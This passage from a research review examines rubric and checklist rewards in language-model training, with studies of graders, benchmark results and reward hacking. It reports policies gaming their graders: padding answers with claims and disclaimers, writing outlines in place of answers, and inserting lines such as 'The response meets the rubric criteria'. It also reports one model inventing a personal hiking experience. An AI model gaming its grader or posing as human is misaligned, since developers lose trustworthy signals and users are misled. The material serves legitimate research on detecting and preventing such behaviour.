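| Nothing | One rating | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Four general criteria | Item by item | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| Reference answer | One rating | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Rubric by o3-mini | One rating | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Rubric by o3-mini | Item by item | 25.6 | 33.3 |
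| Rubric by GPT-4o | One rating | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Rubric by GPT-4o | Item by item | 29.8 | 30.3 |

Showing the grader a rubric raised the HealthBench score by 6 to 7 points, but marking each item separately then lowered it by 2 to 6 points. The row for the four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful) comes closest to testing separate marking alone, because those criteria gave the grader little new information. That row shows no gain over rating without a rubric.

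Most of the rubrics' benefit may have come from the reference answers they were based on. A rubric item that specifies 150 mEq, for example, gives the grader the correct dose. A policy trained with a grader that read the reference answer instead of a rubric and gave one rating scored within half a point of both policies trained on a single rubric-based rating.

The item-by-item reward also used yes-or-no marks and hand-set weights, so the experiment does not show that separate marking is always worse. Gunjal and colleagues blame the weights and suggest that the judge giving one overall rating balanced the criteria better for each prompt. The pitfall items are another possible cause. According to the paper, they were phrased positively, so that meeting one earned credit. But under its instructions, pitfalls begin with phrases such as "Does not mention", and the pitfall in the published medical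 example does, with a negative weight. Unless the team reworded such items before scoring, a weight of +0.8 would have rewarded leaving out the warning, though the judge giving one overall rating could have understood what the item meant.

In another set of runs, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on other HealthBench prompts, using a different version of the rubrics for each policy's reward. The policy trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%, and the one trained with only the essential items scored 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls from the full rubrics did not change the score. Removing the category labels, which told the grader how much each criterion mattered, raised it to 38.8%.

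GPT-4o-mini also judged the HealthBench answers, so the evaluation used the same grader and checklist format as training. That should have favoured the policy trained with item-by-item rewards, so its lower score is stronger evidence against that method. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, avoids both problems but has only 198 questions. The standard deviation of its scores across repeated runs was 1 to 5 points, about as large as the differences between policies. Gunjal and colleagues first claimed relative gains over the unaided rating of up to 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA Diamond. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, those figures were 31% and 7%.

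How much a rubric helped also depended on the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the policy scored 26.7% when the judge was given the rubric and 22.0% when it was not. The gain was less than one percentage point for Qwen judges of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and 2.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. All of these judges gave a single rating.

### Newer comparisons of the two kinds of score

*ARES* (2026) compared several rewards using the same training data and algorithm. The average result was 49.5 with an overall score from a judge without a rubric, 51.8 with a general rubric and 52.7 with a rubric for each question. Most of the improvement therefore came without question-specific criteria, which conflicts with the result for general criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The comparison did not include a judge that sees the rubric but gives a single overall rating, so it cannot show whether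 the gain came from knowing the criteria or from grading them separately.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did include that condition and ran each version three times. The paper's second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, rated both trained policies worse than the untrained model, which scored 33.7. The policy trained on a single rubric-based score received 21.6, and the one trained on item-by-item marks received 14.4.

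There is a theoretical argument for separate marks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) considers a grader that compares two responses and asks how much one verdict reveals about the difference between them on a single criterion. It measures this with Fisher information, which is higher when an observation narrows down an unknown quantity more. For Bradley-Terry verdicts, the information is:

$$I_{\text{separate}} = \beta^2 \, p(1-p), \qquad I_{\text{overall}} = \alpha^2 \beta^2 \, p(1-p)$$

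Here *p* is the probability of the verdict, β describes how consistent the grader is, and α is the criterion's share of the overall judgement. With ten equally important criteria, α is 0.1. When the choice is close, an overall verdict gives about a hundredth as much information about any one criterion as a separate verdict on that criterion does.

But a summed reward needs to measure the total. If errors were independent, averaging ten verdicts would give about a tenth of the error variance of one overall verdict, whether the ten verdicts judged separate criteria or all judged the response overall. For the same compute, separate questions give a better estimate only if the grader answers them more reliably than the overall question, or if it repeats its mistakes less often across different questions than when it answers the same one again.

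### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists for 130,000 real user instructions from WildChat. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced two responses to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as the judge and scored each response on every checklist item from 0 to 100, doing this 25 times per item to reduce noise. If a program could verify an item, such as a required keyword, the researchers averaged the program's result with the judge's score.

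The response with the higher weighted average of item scores counted as better. The team kept the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any single criterion and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward during training, so the policy never received the item scores.

The team also trained policies on preferences from the reward models Skywork, which gives a single score, and ArmoRM, which combines 19 attributes. Two other baselines used the same 72-billion-parameter judge without checklists. It either rated four fixed qualities separately or gave one overall score, again averaged over 25 samples.

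| Source of preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Judge, one overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
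| Judge and programs with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The IFEval figures count prompts on which a response met every instruction exactly, and the FollowBench figures are the average share of constraints met. The AlpacaEval figures correct for length.

Checklists raised every score, though strict IFEval rose by only 0.1, while the more lenient version rose from 75.0 to 77.3. The title's claim holds best for precise instructions. Skywork did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use ordinary requests and measure overall preference.

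IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test a response one requirement at a time, much as the checklists do. This shared format may have helped on InFoBench, where the gain over the starting model was largest (6.0 points). It can't explain all the gains, because Arena-Hard does not share the format and its score still rose by 3.3 points, more than the scores on FollowBench or strict IFEval. A shared grader is a less likely explanation for the gains, because the training grader was a Qwen model, while IFEval checks its requirements with programs and the other four benchmarks normally use GPT-4 models as judges. No human raters judged the trained policies.

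Training with checklists beat training with a single overall score from the same judge on all five benchmarks. Programs account for only part of this gain. On a stricter FollowBench measure, which requires a response to meet every constraint, the checklist-trained policy scored 73.8 without programs and 75.3 with them, compared with 70.3 for the policy trained on overall scores. The checklist method also used more grading, because the judge produced 25 scores for each item instead of 25 for the whole response. With five scores per item, a five-item checklist would need about as many scores as the baseline. Viswanathan and colleagues found that using five scores per item worked about as well as using 25 on IFEval and InFoBench, but less consistently on FollowBench.

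This is fairly good evidence that checklists improve training when the data and the judge stay the same. However, the team did not test a judge that sees the checklist but gives one overall score, so the gain could come from the written criteria alone, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The quality of the criteria clearly mattered, since checklists based only on the instruction raised the strict FollowBench score from 71.4 to 72.8, while those based on flawed answers raised it to 75.3.

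The checklist scores also predicted preferences poorly in one area, the safety part of RewardBench, where the better response scored higher only 71.4% of the time. The researchers say their method cannot replace safety training. In early trials, some policies also learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added an item to every checklist asking whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context.

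### Rubric Anchors and conflicting criteria

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train Rubicon-preview, a model for creative and emotional writing. Their team at Ant Group collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, by language models, or by the two together. Some apply to a whole task or dataset and others to a single prompt. The team wrote the rubrics first, then selected about 5,000 matching training prompts from a collection of more than 900,000.

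Their rewards add rules to a weighted sum. Failing a critical criterion can cancel all the other points, and further improvements on a criterion already satisfied earn less and less. The paper does not compare these rules with a plain weighted sum.

Rubicon-preview averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model it started from, and 68.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. Without Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades writing, the average gain over the starting model falls from 5.2 points to 3.9. The IFEval score fell by 1.9 points. On tests outside the rubrics' subject, one mathematics score rose by 4.2 points, while scores for expert science questions and programming fell by 2.7 and 4.3 points.

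The study did not train a policy on a single score for comparison, so it shows that the whole procedure can improve a model but not that rubrics caused the improvement. Its writing benchmarks rely on model judges, and at least one, WritingBench, scores each text on criteria written for its prompt. Huang and colleagues also gathered human feedback and say that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) independently tested the released model and found a similar pattern. The model improved on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard, but dropped by 2 to 3 points on two tests of instruction following.

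Experiments by Huang and colleagues show how the choice of rubrics produces this trade-off. A policy trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests, and one trained only on instruction-following rubrics lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence. They call this the seesaw effect. Each set of rubrics improved its own target, which is evidence that rubrics give control over training, but the losses are evidence that they also shift errors from one skill to another. The team reduced the conflict by training on instruction-following first and creative tasks afterwards.

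In one published response, Rubicon-preview made up a personal experience, a problem that the benchmarks did not measure. Asked when it had felt most alive, it described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, whereas the starting model replied that it has no personal experiences. The rubric for this prompt rewarded an authentic voice and penalised anything that sounded artificial, but had no item on honesty. Under Sparrow's rules, the answer would probably have counted as posing as human.

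### How much depends on the grader

Even with a written rubric, scores depend on the model that applies it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, using five different judges. The results varied substantially when only the judge changed. A policy that scores well with its training judge may therefore have learned that judge's interpretation of the criteria.

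*Autorubric* (2026) shows how hard it can be to rule this out. It trained a policy on instructions with expert-written criteria, using a Gemini model as the grader. On 81 validation prompts, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. The responses also became a third shorter, so length did not drive the gain. But the paper also used these prompts to choose the best saved version of the policy, which tends to inflate its score. A check with another judge also showed an improvement, but the result was inconclusive. Because that check used new responses as well, it could not isolate the effect of changing the judge.

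Liu and colleagues combined the scores of several judges, giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out responses on which the judges disagreed strongly. This beat each judge used alone on both HealthBench and GPQA Diamond. A plain average of the scores did not beat the best single judge, possibly because the judges share errors or because weaker judges' scores pull the average away from the best judge's.

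## Experiments that look for reward hacking under decomposed rewards

A policy can raise its rubric score by answering better or by exploiting either its grader's mistakes or what the rubric leaves out. Telling these causes apart requires evaluators that the policy never trained against. Researchers first tried this on combined rewards in 2023, before rubrics for individual prompts became common.

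### Rewards that stop tracking quality

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two automatic scores that compare the model's line with the one a person wrote. METEOR measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as a question, and 0 otherwise.

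The researchers trained policies on one score at a time, without a KL penalty, to find out when each score stopped being useful. They judged the results by the average of six other measures, three of overlap with the human line and three of variety in the text. For both scores, this average rose and then fell as the training score increased. They call the turning point the score's proxy point.

They then fitted a surface that predicts the average from both scores. Its highest point, at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, differed from the two points they had found separately. They attribute this to correlation between the scores, since training on one also changes the other. However, they did not vary the correlation, and the best values could also shift whenever the benefit of raising one score depends on the level of the other.

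A sum with fixed weights keeps rewarding a score after it has passed its useful range. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore let the weights change during training:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu} \; v_0(\pi) + \sum_i \mu_i \big(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i\big)$$

Here *vᵢ* is the policy's expected total for score *i*, θᵢ is the target for that score and μᵢ is its weight. The term *v*₀ rewards the policy for staying close to the starting model. The weights adjust automatically, as in *Safe RLHF*, and in one version they can become negative. If the METEOR target is 0.23, the weight rises when the policy scores 0.20 and falls when it scores 0.25. Once the weight drops below zero, the policy earns reward for lowering its METEOR score.

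The version with negative weights did best, slightly ahead of one that only required each score to reach its target. Both beat fixed weights, even though the researchers gave each approach ten preliminary tuning runs. The version with negative weights also held up better than fixed weights when they trained three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

This shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. The researchers chose the six measures because their average rose and then fell under both scores, without trying to match human preferences. They used that average both to set the targets and to judge the outcome. The constraint does not require splitting the reward, since *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied it to a single learned reward model. Splitting the reward gives developers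 more limits to find, and finding each one requires a trusted measure of quality.

### Checking a rubric grader against reference judges

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) looked for the same problem in policies trained on rubrics. One grader supplied the reward. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same responses on the same criteria.

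The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, it trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the other settings the same. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as a grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that cheap graders remain common because strong ones cost much more to run.

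Every 25 training steps, the team found the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three reference judges reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \,\in\, A_t \cap B_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \,\in\, A_t} w_c}$$

Here *A* is the set of newly credited criteria across all the test prompts at step *t*, *B* is the set of criteria that all three judges reject, and *w* is a criterion's weight. An invented rubric about a drug prescription shows how this works:

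| Criterion | Weight | Grader, step 100 | Grader, step 125 | Reference judges, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right drug | 5 | Met | Met | All accept |
| States the starting dose | 4 | Not met | Met | All accept |
| Names two side effects | 3 | Not met | Met | All reject |
| Explains the risk to the kidneys | 2 | Not met | Met | Two reject, one accepts |
| Recommends a follow-up test | 1 | Not met | Not met | All reject |

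The new credit has a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. The item on side effects is the only one that all three judges reject, so the rate is 3/9, or 33%. If two votes were enough to reject an item, the rate would be 5/9, or 56%.

| Subject and grader | Grader's agreement with the reference judges before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
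| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose until or nearly until the end of training, but the reference judges' score levelled off. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters got higher reference scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

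HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. That is a loss of about a fifth of the gain, although the paper's text gives the figure as a quarter. With the strong grader, the score peaked later and higher, at 0.319 at step 350, and was still 0.316 at step 450. The better grader improved the result of training and delayed the decline, much as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

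Graders would give some wrong credit even if the policy exploited nothing. The reference judges gave the untrained model credit for about 29% of the medical rubric weight. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 3.2%, so roughly 16% of the credit it gave that model would have been wrong, which is within the 15–21% range seen during training. The same calculation for the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, gives about 31%, far below the 65% it reached. Ordinary error may therefore account for most of GPT-OSS-120B's rate, but not most of GPT-4o-mini's. The comparison is approximate because the error rates come from a majority vote of the judges, while the exploitation rate requires all three to agree.

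The reference judges can also be wrong. When the team compared models with medical and science experts on a separate set of responses, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the three reference judges did. Its average F1 score across passes and failures was 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The reference judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. So when GPT-OSS-120B and the reference judges disagree, there is little reason to assume the judges are right.

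The rise under the weak grader might be partly because the policy had few real improvements left to make. Once a policy has met the criteria it can meet, a larger share of any new credit comes from grading errors. Even if so, continued training would still have been mostly rewarding those errors.

### Three kinds of grader mistake

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the grader and the judges and described in one sentence why each mistake happened. The researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here are invented:

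| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Recommends iron tablets and explains when to take them | Recommends the tablets only |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says that the patient needs urgent care | Lists alarming symptoms but does not say what to do |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that vitamin C helps the body absorb iron | Says that diet affects iron levels |

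The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions were similar for both and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the mistakes reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics rather than a problem specific to one model.

In about a third of the cases, a criterion had two requirements and the grader checked only one. This partly reflects incomplete splitting, since a rubric writer could turn such a criterion into two items. Splitting would not help when a grader accepts a vague statement in place of a precise one.

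Each grader marked all of a prompt's criteria in one call, so one verdict could have influenced the next. In the comparison with medical experts, however, marking each criterion in a separate call changed agreement by less than 1.5 points. Using separate calls therefore seems to have mattered much less than the choice of model.

### Detecting the plateau without other judges

Running three frontier judges throughout training is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a sign of exploitation in the policy itself. They had the policy write ten responses per question with the rubric in its prompt, and compared how probable those responses were with and without the rubric. What they call the self-internalization gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If these are −0.9 and −0.5, the gap is −0.4. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns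 to write such responses without seeing the rubric.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak grader, the training reward did not show when the reference score peaked. In the medical runs with that grader, across three policy sizes, stopping when the training reward peaked would have lost 0.45 to 1.81 points of reference score on a 100-point scale. Stopping when the gap peaked would have lost at most 0.13. These losses are small, so the weak grader's main effect was to waste the later part of training, with only a modest fall in quality as measured by the rubric.

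### Better by the rubric, worse without it

All the measures so far assume that the rubric describes a good answer. To test that assumption, the team compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader to its starting model on 500 prompts. The three reference judges preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they did not have it.

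Without the rubric, the judges rated each response from 1 to 7 on five qualities and gave it an overall rating. The team repeated the comparison with HealthBench prompts:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
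| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained policy's responses were also nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters compared with 2,086.

A stronger grader reduced the decline but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of the four runs, judges without the rubric preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time.

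Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by what the grader must check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something accounted for 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require general accuracy or the absence of something undesirable.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met by the starting model | Met by the trained policy |
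|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Something the response must avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| General accuracy | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, improved most. The criteria that require specific statements encourage some accuracy, because the required statement is usually true. But they don't penalise false statements elsewhere in the response, so a policy can include ten claims to earn credit for three. This fits the theorem about omitted attributes, and Gao and colleagues could not capture this kind of gap between labels and intent.

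The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. As a policy met more of the criteria that reward content, its answers to the same prompt became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The share of claims that were false barely changed (its correlation with the criteria met was −0.008). The policy therefore seems to have added errors mainly by making more claims.

The judges without the rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. They also had to rate conciseness separately. These are reasonable standards for medical advice, but they penalise the kind of response that rubric training produced. Judges asked a more open question might have preferred the starting model less often.

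Disagreement was milder on HealthBench, whose criteria give 22.5% of the weight to accuracy and things to avoid. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 57% when they did not. This does not show that a more balanced rubric would train a better policy, because the test used the same policy as before, which was trained on the original rubrics.

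The policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, yet judges who read the answers without the criteria rated them slightly worse overall. HealthBench scores answers with a checklist, so it may not detect harm done by training on another checklist. This also casts doubt on the results of Gunjal et al. and Liu et al., who both relied on HealthBench to show that rubric training worked.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluators are all language models, which may miss the same problems as the graders. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much results vary between training runs. They did not change the rubrics to see whether the decline disappeared, which would directly test their explanation. Since they trained no policy on a single overall score, the experiment shows that rubric rewards can be hacked but not whether they are easier or harder to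 hack than other rewards.

### Responses that claim to satisfy the rubric

Some policies learn to add statements to their answers saying that the grader's criteria have been met. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found this while comparing two ways of preparing a model for rubric training. In the baseline, the model first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric. In their method, on-policy distillation (OPD), the larger model guided the smaller one token by token as it wrote its own answers. Both models then trained on rubric rewards from Qwen3-32B.

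One science question required deriving a formula in statistical physics. The baseline policy wrote that it had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." This response received full marks. The other policy wrote out formulas and received 0.648.

To measure how common this was, the researchers searched the responses for phrases that mention the rubric or claim that the response is correct or complete. They then had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged responses again, with new instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that supports each criterion about content. They removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

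| Policy after 600 steps of rubric training | Responses flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation first (baseline) | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distillation first | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Responses that the search did not flag kept their original scores, so the flagged responses in the baseline must have lost an average of about 0.57. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions; checking the quotations lowered the baseline's score only from 0.422 to 0.404.

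The second row is a weak control because the researchers regraded too few of those responses to show how much the stricter instructions would lower the scores of ordinary answers. In a separate comparison on held-out prompts, GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every response. The baseline scored 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the researchers' method scored 0.735 and 0.829. The two comparisons used different judges and responses, but the second gives no sign of such a large drop.

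The claims may have come from the imitation stage. The larger model had instructions to maximise its rubric score, so its answers may have included some claims of compliance, which rubric training then made more common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the general process amplification, in which strong optimisation turns small flaws in a reward into systematic exploitation.

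Removing the instruction to maximise the score did not solve the problem. In another baseline run, the policy learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it wrote instructions such as "provide a quantitative example" and earned 30 out of 30 points. By step 896, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of responses, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. Some of the flagged responses may have been genuine advice, but most of the lost credit was for content the judge could not find when required to quote it.

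This kind of hacking can cause errors on many criteria at once, because a single sentence claiming that the response is complete, accurate and clearly organised can mislead the grader on each of them. In the baseline at step 600, all eight responses received full rubric marks for 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric gave GRPO no signal for separating good responses from bad ones on those prompts. The same claims might also mislead a judge that gives one overall score, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

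### Evidence that better rubrics delay the decline

Other researchers report that rubrics reduce over-optimisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that over-optimisation depends mainly on whether the reward distinguishes excellent responses from merely good ones. *AutoRule* (2025) also reports less over-optimisation with rule-based rewards.

The argument in *Chasing the Tail* starts from the fact that training makes high-scoring responses exponentially more likely. Suppose that the true quality of a model's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the grader's scores have the same spread but may put responses in the wrong order. If *q*(*s*) is the true quality of a response that the grader scores *s*, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the trained policy's average true quality is a weighted average:

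$$\bar q = \frac{\int_0^1 q(s)\, e^{s/\beta}\, ds}{\int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\, ds}$$

The exponential gives the highest scores by far the most influence. The formula leads to these averages, compared with 0.5 before training:

| Grader | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 (stronger optimisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every response correctly | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the order of the worse half | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Reverses the order of the better half | 0.60 | 0.51 |

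Scoring mistakes on poor responses hardly matter because the trained policy seldom writes such responses, but mistakes on good responses produce the familiar pattern in which quality rises and then falls. However, the derivation assumes that any two responses of equal quality get the same score, so it leaves out cases where a policy raises its score by adding length or claims of compliance without improving quality.

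If two good responses both fully satisfy a rubric, their scores don't show which is better. One method gives GPT-4.1 two strong responses and the current rubric, and asks it to add or rewrite criteria so that the rubric distinguishes them. In one medical example, both responses correctly diagnosed a dangerous blood clot and scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric included a new criterion about urgent imaging, which only one response had recommended. The most thorough version repeats this process with the best responses from a pool written by 16 models.

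The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each rubric, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. GPT-4.1 then compared the results with responses from Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. For health questions, the researchers also trained policies on ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, which gives a direct comparison between rubrics and single scores:

| Source of reward | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench |
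|---|---|---|
| Single score, trained on the starting model's responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Single score, trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Single score, trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

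The unrefined rubric won fewer comparisons than any of the three single scores, though it roughly matched the better two on HealthBench. The best refined rubric beat all three single scores on both measures. The gain thus came from better criteria, since splitting the judgement was not enough by itself.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because GPT-4.1 supplied both the preferences for the reward models and the rubrics. But the single score came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics. The best rubric also drew on responses from many more models. A single overall rating from GPT-4.1-mini, with the same responses as examples, might have closed some of the gap. GPT-4.1 also judged the win rate, so training on its rubrics could have taught the policy to write answers that GPT-4.1 favors, as well as medically better ones.

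The claim about over-optimisation rests on longer training runs. With the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With the most refined rubrics, they stayed high until late in training before declining. This is good evidence that better rubrics delay over-optimisation. But these runs compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so they do not show that performance would have declined sooner with a single score as the reward.

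### Why the results differ, and the missing comparison

The rubric studies differ in more than their conclusions:

| Study | Training grader | Policy before rubric training | Length of training | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | An instruction-tuned model | Five passes through the prompts | The policy before training |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | A model that had imitated or learned from a larger one | 600 to 896 steps | Two ways of preparing the policy |
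| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | A base model | Two passes, with longer runs for some rubrics | Other rubrics and single-score reward models |

Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the conflict. Before training, the policy in *Chasing the Tail* won only 10.8% of its health comparisons, so it had much to gain from learning what a complete answer contains. Mahmoud and colleagues began with a model that already answered questions competently, so added content could more easily become padding. Their judges were also told to penalise errors in long lists, while the judge in *Chasing the Tail* was told to ignore length. Rubric training could therefore improve a weak model at first and still harm a competent one later.

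To settle whether splitting reduces reward hacking, researchers would need to compare a split reward and a single one at the same amount of optimisation, which is hard to define. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-*n* sampling does for the same amount of optimisation, so KL divergence is not a reliable measure of optimisation across methods. Using one algorithm for both rewards avoids this problem, but equal numbers of training steps may still apply unequal pressure if one reward varies more than the other.

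The single-score comparison in *Chasing the Tail* used the same training settings for the rubrics and the reward models, but it gives only one result per method. Without results from several points in training, it cannot show which reward peaked first or how far quality then fell. The SMORM experiments did track quality as optimisation increased, but the benefit seems to have come from training the reward model on attribute ratings, not from splitting the reward.

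*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to isolating the effect of splitting the reward. In its comparison, scoring each rubric item separately did worse than giving a single rubric-based rating. Repeating that comparison with several graders, and having people judge the responses at regular intervals during training, would show whether separate scores also make quality peak earlier.

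## Trials of fixes for reward hacking with rubrics

Researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by combining the grader's verdicts differently, varying which criteria count, and changing the criteria themselves. The most controlled trial, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changed only how the verdicts were combined into a reward and kept the criteria, the training grader and the optimiser the same.

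### Why easy criteria win

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts, using rubrics of about 30 criteria. They then measured coverage, which is the usual HealthBench score, and appropriateness, which uses a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text. The models never trained on either set of criteria, and their rewards did not come from the reference judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

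Training with the usual weighted sum raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of these runs, more than half of the drop occurred in the first 50 of 300 steps. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy gave a 10,890-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The researchers blame the weighted sum's bias towards easy criteria, and they checked for it without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a 100-point scale:

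| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | Protocol-level rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

If these effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and mentions one more medical term gains about 6 points under the weighted sum. The other two rewards remove most or all of that gain, but none of the three deducts much for deleting the key advice.

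### Criteria that must hold together

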